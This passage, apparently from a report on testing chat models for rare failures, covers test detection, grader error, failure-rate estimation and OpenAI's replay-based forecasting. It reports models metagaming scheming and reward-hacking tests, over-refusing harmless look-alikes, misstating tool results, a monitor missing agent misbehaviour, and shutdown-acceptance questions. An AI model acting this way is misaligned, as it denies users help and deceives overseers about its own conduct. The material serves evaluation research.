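The researchers applied these measures to real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and several traditional evaluations. In a replay, the model writes a new answer to a real conversation prefix. Some of the evaluations tested for scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims of its own, and for reward hacking, where it exploits the scoring without doing the task as intended.

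| Material | Detected as a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of coding, maths and question answering | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

The detection figures show that the model can recognise these tests when asked, but not that it thinks about being tested every time. In the reward-hacking tests, the detector recognised every trajectory, but the model stated its awareness in only 1.2% of them.

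A model may also recognize a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and could partly distinguish tests from ordinary conversations using the models' internal activity. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one.

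The 99% recognition rate in OpenAI's comparison may not hold for hand-written messages from distressed users, because none of the tests consisted of such messages. The detector also relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In real traffic, its false alarms mostly involved people doing something test-like, such as trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

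*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell tests from real use across a broader mix of 746 transcripts, including chat. The models did well but not perfectly, with AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5.

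*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists rigid formatting, artificial names or websites, and familiar benchmark questions among the clues that reveal a test. A careful writer can remove all of these, but hiding that a situation is unusual is harder. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, because the task itself is suspicious.

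The same problem can affect messages that real users do send, if those messages are much more common in tests. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's conversations is a test, and a type of message makes up 10% of tests but only 0.01% of real conversations. Ten million conversations would then contain 1,000 test messages of this type and about 999 real ones. For a model that had learned these proportions, a message of this type would indicate about a 50% chance of a test, however natural the wording. Distressed people do write to chatbots, so this problem is probably smaller for tests of their messages than for tests of situations no deployed model has faced.

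Telling the model that the conversation is real doesn't solve the problem. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that explicitly telling the model it was talking to real users did not effectively convince it, and that the style of the prompts could override this statement.

A better check is to mix the invented messages with real ones on similar subjects and ask a detector to tell them apart. If it flags 60% of the invented messages and 5% of the real ones, the tester can read its reasons and rewrite the messages. The tester should also compare the failure rates on flagged and unflagged messages. Similar rates would be some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain the result, though the flagged messages may differ in other ways.

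Long conversations need extra care because the model's earlier answers can also look artificial. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how much real coding conversations seemed like tests. The effect persisted after they regenerated up to nine messages at the end. A tester who invents a long conversation should therefore have the model under test write its own earlier answers. The real conversations used for comparison should come from the same family of models.

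### Good answers and harmless look-alikes

A tester also has to decide what the model should do. This is fairly simple for a question about polling hours, where an official source gives the answer, but harder for a message from someone in distress, where a refusal can itself be a failure.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for a grant programme launched in 2026, asks evaluators to count two failures: harmful compliance, where the answer harms the user, and over-refusal, where the model refuses or hedges on a request it should answer. Anthropic lists measuring only one of them as a common fault in evaluations.

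To measure over-refusal, each risky type needs harmless look-alikes, which are messages that share its subject or wording but call for a different answer. The message about aircraft stealing thoughts could have several:

| Message | A good answer |
|---|---|
| The user says aircraft overhead are stealing their thoughts | Takes the fear seriously without confirming the belief, and encourages the user to seek help |
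| The user says aircraft overhead keep them awake | Gives practical advice about noise and sleep |
| A novelist wants a scene in which a character believes aircraft steal thoughts | Writes the scene |
| The user's brother believes aircraft steal his thoughts | Explains how to talk to him and find help, without treating the user as ill |

A model that refuses to discuss aircraft and gives a helpline number whenever they are mentioned might pass a test made up only of delusional messages, but it would fail all three look-alikes. The tester should report the failure rates for risky messages and look-alikes separately, because on a set of 90 risky messages and 10 look-alikes, a model that handles every risky message well and every look-alike badly would score 90% overall.

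Look-alikes matter even more in real use, where they may greatly outnumber the risky messages. If 100 people complain about aircraft noise for each person with a delusion about aircraft, a model that mistakes 2% of the complaints for psychosis will wrongly treat two people as ill for each person with the delusion.

Look-alikes can also reveal whether a model becomes more cautious because it recognises a test. If it does, its results on risky messages may improve while its results on look-alikes get worse. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that earlier studies link stated awareness of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. Both kinds of message should come from the same source. If a language model writes the risky messages and the look-alikes come from real conversations, the model under test could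 respond to the difference in style.

Anthropic recommends covering several levels of severity, with clear criteria separating them, and involving clinical experts in cases near the border between pass and fail. A user who wonders whether the neighbours are watching may need a different answer from one who is certain of it. The experts should also account for region and language, since slang, cultural norms and crisis services such as helplines vary.

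As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. Those numbers may be hard to reach for a very rare type of message. If the writers expand 20 distinct cases into 1,000 messages, the tester should report both numbers.

### Grader error when failures are rare

A good definition still has to be applied accurately to each answer, and even a small error rate causes problems when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in one of every 10,000 responses. A grader catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good responses. In a million responses, there are 100 failures and 999,900 good answers:

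```
failures flagged      =     100 × 0.95 =     95
good answers flagged  = 999,900 × 0.01 =  9,999
share of flags that are right = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%
```

Under 1% of the grader's flags are correct, and the raw count of flags implies a failure rate of about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. Classifiers that look for rare messages have the same problem, but here it affects the judgement of the model's answers.

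The tester might instead find a message type on which the model fails half the time. In 200 responses to such messages, the same grader would catch 95 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag only one of the 100 good answers. An expert who reviewed every flagged response would read 96 responses instead of 10,094 to find the same number of failures.

The table shows how the grader's reliability depends on the failure rate of the responses it examines.

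| True failure rate | Share of responses flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.94% |
| 1% | 1.94% | 49% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 91% |
| 50% | 48% | 99% |

Targeted probing helps only when failures are common within the chosen type. If a model fails on one in 10,000 delusional messages, testing only delusional messages leaves the grader's problem unchanged. The tester would have to find a narrower type in which failures are common, such as delusional messages late in a long conversation.

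As with counts of rare messages, correcting for false alarms requires an accurate false-alarm rate. If the rate were actually 0.9% instead of the assumed 1%, the grader would flag about 9,094 of the million responses. Subtracting the roughly 10,000 false alarms expected at 1% would give a negative number of failures. If half the responses were failures, the same mistake would hardly affect the estimate.

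Requiring two graders to agree would help if they made independent mistakes. Among the million responses, they would then both flag about 90 failures and 100 good answers, so nearly half of the responses flagged by both would be failures. But two language models may well make mistakes on the same answers, so the improvement could be much smaller.

The grader's error rates may also differ on the rare type. Accuracy on ordinary conversations is weak evidence of accuracy on replies to people with delusions, because a warm and fluent reply may subtly confirm the belief. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the overall quality of customer-service conversations higher than people did, by 18% of the scale. A grader with a similar bias would miss failures. Williams and colleagues add that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's reasoning, so graders could become less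 accurate if future models reveal less of it.

Anthropic recommends using a different model for grading from the one under test, checking graders against expert labels, and reporting how often they agree. For a rare type of message, the experts should label answers to both the risky messages and the harmless ones that resemble them, since the grader may be too lenient on one group and too strict on the other. Experts also disagree with one another, as they did in OpenAI's mental-health study, so a grader that matches one expert 95% of the time may have learned that expert's preferences.

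Experts also need to read some of the answers that the grader passed, because reviewing only the flagged answers never uncovers a missed failure. In the sample of 200 responses, the grader passes 104 answers, including five failures, and an expert could read all 104 in a day or two. In the sample of a million, the five missed failures are among nearly 990,000 passed answers.

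## Estimating the failures that testing has not yet found

Even a test set with realistic messages and an accurate grader misses some failures. The message that causes a failure may be rare, or the model may only rarely give a bad answer to it. A chat model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message differently each time. Most tests collect only one answer to each message, which makes them poor at finding bad answers that the model rarely gives.

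If a message has an elicitation probability of 1%, a single test passes 99% of the time. A tester needs 299 tests of that message for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 29 at the 10% rate considered earlier. If one message in 10,000 belongs to a certain type and the model fails on 1% of those messages, one answer in a million is a failure of this kind, which amounts to 1,000 failures a day at a billion messages a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

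In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test misses when it checks only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open models and compared each model's most predictable answer to each request with 10,000 random ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
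|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The lowest figures in the last column could be mostly grading errors, because the grader checks 10,000 answers per request and could wrongly flag any of them. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in 50,000, about 18% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. But the same grader judged all five models, so errors at that rate can hardly explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

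Small changes in wording can also greatly affect how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer about once in eight million tries, but 28% of the time for the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the effect of a typical one, but it shows that a result for one wording can reveal little about another.

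Tests with one answer per message also can't show how failures are spread across messages. Suppose model A always fails on the same 1% of messages, while model B fails on 1% of its answers to every message. Both score 99%. The developer of model A should look for what the bad messages have in common. Model B's failures have no such pattern, but anyone who sends it the same message 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Sending a sample of the messages repeatedly would tell the two models apart.

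Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found failures that cluster as in model A. They changed the names and numbers in several school maths problems to make about 100,000 variants of each. On one problem, 82% of an open model's failures came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. However, they counted a failure only if a majority vote over many answers was wrong, which removes occasional errors, so failures in single chat answers are probably less concentrated.

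### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) to the power of n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

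| Tests, all passed | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures a day at a billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Ruling out a high rate also takes far fewer tests than measuring a low one. A tester who sees no failures in 300,000 tests can rule out a rate above one in 100,000. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million tests, although sampling failure-prone inputs more often and reweighting the results can reduce the number.

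The bound on the failure rate applies only to the mix of messages in the test. A thousand tests drawn from ordinary traffic would probably include no messages with signs of psychosis or mania, so a model that fails on every such message could still pass. Fifty tests using only these messages, all without a failure, would put the upper bound on the model's failure rate for them at about 6%. If the model receives 100,000 such messages a day, it could still fail on about 6,000 of them.

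The tests must also be independent. If writers expand 20 distinct cases into 1,000 messages, and the model tends to handle all versions of a case alike, the real limit is closer to the 14% for 20 tests than to the 0.3% for 1,000. A developer who repairs three failures and reruns the same tests can't use the formula either, because the repairs were aimed at those messages. The formula would require a run with no failures on new messages. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the limit rises by a quarter.

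### Estimating the missing kinds of failure

The tester can sort the failures that testing has found into kinds, such as "confirms a delusion" or "gives an outdated polling time". Suppose 10,000 random tests find 40 kinds of failure, of which 12 occur only once and 6 occur twice. The tests came close to missing the 12 kinds that occur only once, so the number of such kinds indicates how many others the tests missed.

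The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new kind is the number of kinds seen once, f1, divided by the number of tests, n:

```
f1 / n = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%
```

We can see why by setting aside each of the 10,000 tests in turn and checking whether it shows a kind that is absent from all the others. Exactly 12 do. The next test is much like one of these set-aside tests, so it should show a new kind about 0.12% of the time, or once in roughly 830 tests.

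The Chao1 estimate concerns how many kinds there are. It uses f1, the number of kinds seen twice, f2, and the total number of kinds found:

```
kinds found + f1² / (2 × f2) = 40 + 144 / 12 = 52
```

This is an estimate of the minimum. Suppose a certain kind would turn up λ times in 10,000 tests on average. If tests are independent and the kind is rare, the tests miss it with probability e^(−λ), find it once with probability λe^(−λ), and find it twice with probability (λ²/2)e^(−λ). Adding these up over all kinds gives the expected values of f0 (the number of missed kinds), f1 and f2. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives

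```
f1² ≤ f0 × 2 × f2,   so   f0 ≥ f1² / (2 × f2)
```

The two sides are equal only if every kind is equally common. If a few kinds are common and many are very rare, as seems likely for chat failures, far more than 12 kinds could be missing. Neither estimate measures severity, so the missing 0.12% could include a failure worse than any of the 40.

Both results are rough because the counts are so small. A common approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.02% to 0.22% for the chance of a new kind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in an analysis of facts in training data, quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare each kind is. For 10,000 tests, it limits the error only to about 5 percentage points either way, about forty times the estimate. Reducing that limit to 0.12 points would take about 18 million tests.

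The estimate also depends on how the tester groups failures. If a reviewer decides that two of the kinds seen once are the same, f1 falls to 10, f2 rises to 7, and Chao1 gives about 46 kinds. If the reviewer splits one of the kinds seen twice into two, Chao1 gives about 61. Grading errors can distort the estimate more. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 tests. Many of these might look like unique failures and could account for most of the 12 kinds seen once. People should therefore set the grouping rules in advance and read every failure counted in f1 and f2 before anyone relies on these estimates.

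### From codebreaking to software testing

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the first estimate while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing, treating test inputs as animals and program behaviours as species.

In Böhme's main example, a testing tool called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program that reads image files. Böhme counted each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. No input had crashed the program. Böhme takes seven in a million as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability, and *Assurances in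 Software Testing* (2018) gives the same interpretation for any run that finds no error.

When testing finds no failures, though, the 3/n rule gives a tighter upper limit, about 150 times lower for 63.6 million independent inputs. Counting species is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing. In Böhme's example, the chance of finding a new path fell to about eight in ten million after another 12 hours, which suggests that the fuzzer was running out of new paths to find.

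The number of paths was harder to estimate. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao1 formula put the total at about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. An estimate of the minimum should not fall this far as evidence comes in, and the drop is too large to be chance. The likely reason is that the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths, while the formula assumes independent draws. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) questions these estimates more generally, and notes that they can't be checked against the true number of reachable parts of a real program because nobody can work that number out.

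A fuzzer's inputs are also nothing like a user's behaviour. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply f1/n to reports from people who try a product before its release. If each report comes from a random user, the result estimates the chance that a user meets a defect that testing missed, which is what a developer needs to know before a release. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although they call it a conservative one. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples, so a developer who wants a safety margin has to add one.

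Applications to language models have mostly counted things other than failures. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked models to name mathematical theorems 30,000 times, 20 at a time. The version of GPT-4o they tested named 702 theorems that the researchers could verify, and a smoothed form of the Good-Turing method gave an estimated total of 1,189. This estimate extrapolates to 100 times as many answers, whereas Böhme reports that ecologists normally advise extrapolating to no more than twice the original sample. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) tested several estimators on a much smaller sample, 15 answers to one question about oil-producing countries, and the Chao-type estimators overestimated the total.

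The basic data for estimating how many kinds of chat failure remain unfound are missing. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that published lists of language-model errors give only the final number of kinds, without showing how it grew as researchers examined more failures. A company with 10,000 graded conversations could easily check the method by making the estimate from a random half, then counting how often a new kind appears in the other half.

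### Forecasting the worst message from elicitation probabilities

Counting kinds works only after something has failed. Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures from a test in which every answer was acceptable. If one message draws a dangerous answer once in a billion tries and another once in a thousand, both will probably pass a single test, but the second is much closer to failing. The method uses these differences to predict how risky the riskiest message will be in a much larger set:

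1. Take m messages from the distribution of interest, for example 1,000, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share of messages that score higher still. In a set of 1,000, about one message in 1,000 reaches the top score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth.
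4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer messages reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of messages expected in deployment, and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

The double logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all sit next to zero. It also keeps forecast probabilities from exceeding 100%, however far the line extends. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest values in samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at high scores.

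If Q is the score that one message in n reaches, then

```
log(1/n) = aQ + b
 −log n  = aQ + b
      Q  = −(log n + b) / a
      p  = exp(−exp(−Q))
```

The equation that Jones and colleagues print for Q has the wrong sign in front of b.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 messages, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. If the fitted line passes through both points, a is about −4.51 and b is about −15.6, which gives the following forecasts.

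| One message in | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.44 | 0.001% | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.42 | 1.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.91 | 8.3% | forecast |

A test of 1,000 messages with one answer each would probably show no failures here. But among 100,000 messages, the worst one is forecast to get the bad answer about one time in twelve. The misprinted sign would put the last row above 99%.

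The tester can read the same line in the other direction to find how many messages exceed a given elicitation probability. In the example, one message in 100,000 exceeds 8.3%. The tester can also use the line to estimate the chance of at least one bad answer when every message gets one answer. This chance can be high even if no message is very risky. If a million messages each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

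### How well the forecasts worked

The main experiment used the model-written requests mentioned earlier, with 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the true maximum. They did this for two Claude models and their base models, the versions not yet trained as assistants. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes a log-normal distribution, instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

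The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, because they make a model look safer than it is. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The average error fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude as the test grew from 100 requests to 1,000.

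These figures describe the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance. A computer can calculate this without generating any answers, but a model could give the same information worded in many other ways. Jones and colleagues so ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times, and they counted the answers that contained a key term. Three-quarters of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. A key term is an imperfect sign of a dangerous answer because it could also appear in a safety warning.

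In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, a model wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a chatbot) for assistants with different jobs and personalities. The model under test then answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, its advantage over the baseline was smaller, with an error of 14 points compared with 18. A multiple-choice answer may also differ from what the model would do in an open conversation.

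Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by steering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. If an answer has a probability of one in 10,000 from the real model and one in ten from the steered one, each time it appears in the steered model's output counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates of rare outputs could also be used in forecasts of this kind.

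Angell and colleagues then accurately forecast the worst case among unseen requests. But they had taken 309 requests with 25 rewordings each and randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to the test set. Nearly every request therefore had some version in the test set, and the "unseen" requests were mostly new phrasings of familiar ones, which are an easier test of the forecasts than requests on new subjects would be.

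### When the straight line fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in the public dataset WildChat. It measured the probability that a model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

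They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the tested messages and that the test set includes the kinds of message that will score highest in deployment. Suppose one message in 100,000 belongs to a kind that the model handles very badly. A test of 1,000 messages will probably include none of them, so its ten highest scores will all come from other kinds. A deployment of a million messages will include about ten of them. The forecast can therefore be far too low even if the line fits the test scores perfectly.

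This may explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. All their requests about a substance came from one model following one set of instructions, so the set was less likely to contain a rare and much riskier kind of message. Real traffic is more mixed. The fitting method may also partly explain why few of their forecasts were underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. This partly offsets errors in the other direction, but not by an amount that can be relied on as a safety margin.

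Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by fine-tuning it so that its highest scores lie close to the line. In a game where users tried to extract a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They warn that the training might lower a model's scores without making it safer, for instance if the model reveals the password later in its answer, and recommend checking it with measurements that the training didn't use. In their own check, they sampled longer answers from the trained models and found no revealed passwords.

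The forecast also becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the test. The largest deployment in the main experiment was 900 times the size of the test, but forecasting from 1,000 messages to a billion, a single day's traffic, extends the line a million-fold. In the worked example, each tenfold increase in messages multiplies −log p by 0.6, so the forecast for the worst message of the day would be about 72%. If the true factor were 0.8, the forecast would be about 16%. Ten scores from one test may not be enough to tell these factors apart, so a tester should repeat the fit on several test sets and report the range.

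### Why the source of the tests matters

The 3/n rule, the Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates and the straight-line forecast all assume that the tests are drawn at random from the distribution of interest. For claims about users, that is the distribution of messages in deployment, and the most direct way to approximate it is to replay a random sample of real conversations. If the test messages come from a grid of features instead, a 0.12% chance of a new kind of failure applies to the next message from the grid, not to the next message from a user.

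Searches that learn from earlier answers cause a further problem because each new test depends on the previous ones. A search like STELLAR's, which tends to repeat the same fault, may find few kinds of fault exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate will then be close to zero, even if most of the range remains untested. Such a search can also find more than forecast. Ten minutes into one of Böhme's runs, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of a program's statements and was forecast to reach 71.7% by 15 minutes. It reached 83.3% because it had entered a new part of the program.

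An adaptive search can still yield probabilities if it keeps track of them from the start. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, and vary them, discarding any variation whose result falls below a severity threshold. They then raise the threshold and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the threshold after three rounds marks the worst thousandth of the original distribution. With as few as 200 tests, this gave estimates of how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But the prompts come from a mathematical distribution built on another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

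Even a random sample of past conversations leaves out any conversation the sampling could not have selected. If the sample contains only English conversations, all of these calculations give the same result whether the model answers Spanish messages well or fails on every one.

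## Replaying real conversations to estimate how often a model misbehaves

A company that already runs a chat model doesn't have to write its test messages or choose them by hand. It can draw a random sample of recent conversations and have an unreleased model answer them. A message about aircraft stealing thoughts then has the same chance of selection as a request for a pancake recipe, even if nobody at the company has ever thought of testing delusions. Williams and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure named Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026. It has five steps:

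1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete whatever came after.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, then freeze the grading instructions for every kind. The share of new answers that the grader flags for a given kind is the forecast of its rate after release.
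5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations. Check whether the list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast came.

Freezing the grading instructions prevents a change of definition from looking like a change in the model. But the final check can't detect the grader's mistakes, because they affect both the forecast and the outcome. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, for example, the grader flagged only 5.2 answers in 100,000 for reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. At a rate that low, most of the flags could be false alarms and the forecast could still look accurate.

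### Coverage as a matter of sample size and auditing

Williams and colleagues argue that replay largely frees testers from having to think of every situation, but they must still replay enough conversations and audit them well enough to notice misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), coverage then grows with the computing power a company uses rather than with the work of writing more tests.

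A large enough sample should include even rare types of message that nobody thought to list, as long as the sampling can reach them. If one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, 200,000 replayed conversations will include about 20 such messages, which is too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

Auditing is harder because the auditor has to recognise a fault that nobody has described to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a relevant experiment with a monitor that rates misbehaviour by the company's internal coding agents from 0 to 4. Staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI took cases that belonged at level 3 and removed the matching category, or almost all its detail, from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3, so most would have missed the usual review. An auditor of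 chat conversations might do better or worse, but replaying more conversations wouldn't fix this kind of weakness.

### Forecasts for three GPT-5 releases

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, unsafe answers about self-harm and false claims about using a tool. For each release after GPT-5, the researchers made forecasts by replaying conversations from the previous model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release. They then improved the procedure and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

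The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real messages that drew bad answers from earlier models. If a new model does worse on these than its predecessor, the tests predict that the misbehaviour will become more common. The tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

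The advantage is probably smaller than it looks from these figures. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Over all 27 comparisons, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16.

A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5, but can see how large a change replay forecasts. In the published figures, replay forecast a change of at least that size in 12 cases and got the direction right in ten. The size of the change could be far off, however. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, replay showed unsafe answers about self-harm falling from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, while the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

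Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

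Replay did better than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score across all 20, based on how surprising each observed count was given the forecast, was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well about 66% of the time. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many respects, and that replay has a bias that matters most when rates change little. Replay had the smaller error for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

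The table shows some of the rates, per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts as true despite contrary reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
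| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Replay correctly forecast that misstated tool results would triple, which no one could have predicted from the old rate. But for the three kinds of misbehavior most relevant to users in distress, the old rate was slightly closer to the actual rate than the forecast was. The difference means little for reinforced delusions, because at the forecast rate a replay of 200,000 conversations contains only about six such answers. The error for emotional reliance is more worrying, because that forecast rests on about 21 answers and chance is unlikely to explain why it was too low by a factor of three.

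The researchers also converted the Challenging Prompts results into predicted rates for GPT-5.4. Replay was more accurate than these predictions for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047), but this is weak evidence because the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts they had registered before the release, the same test gave p = 0.13.

### Calculator hacking

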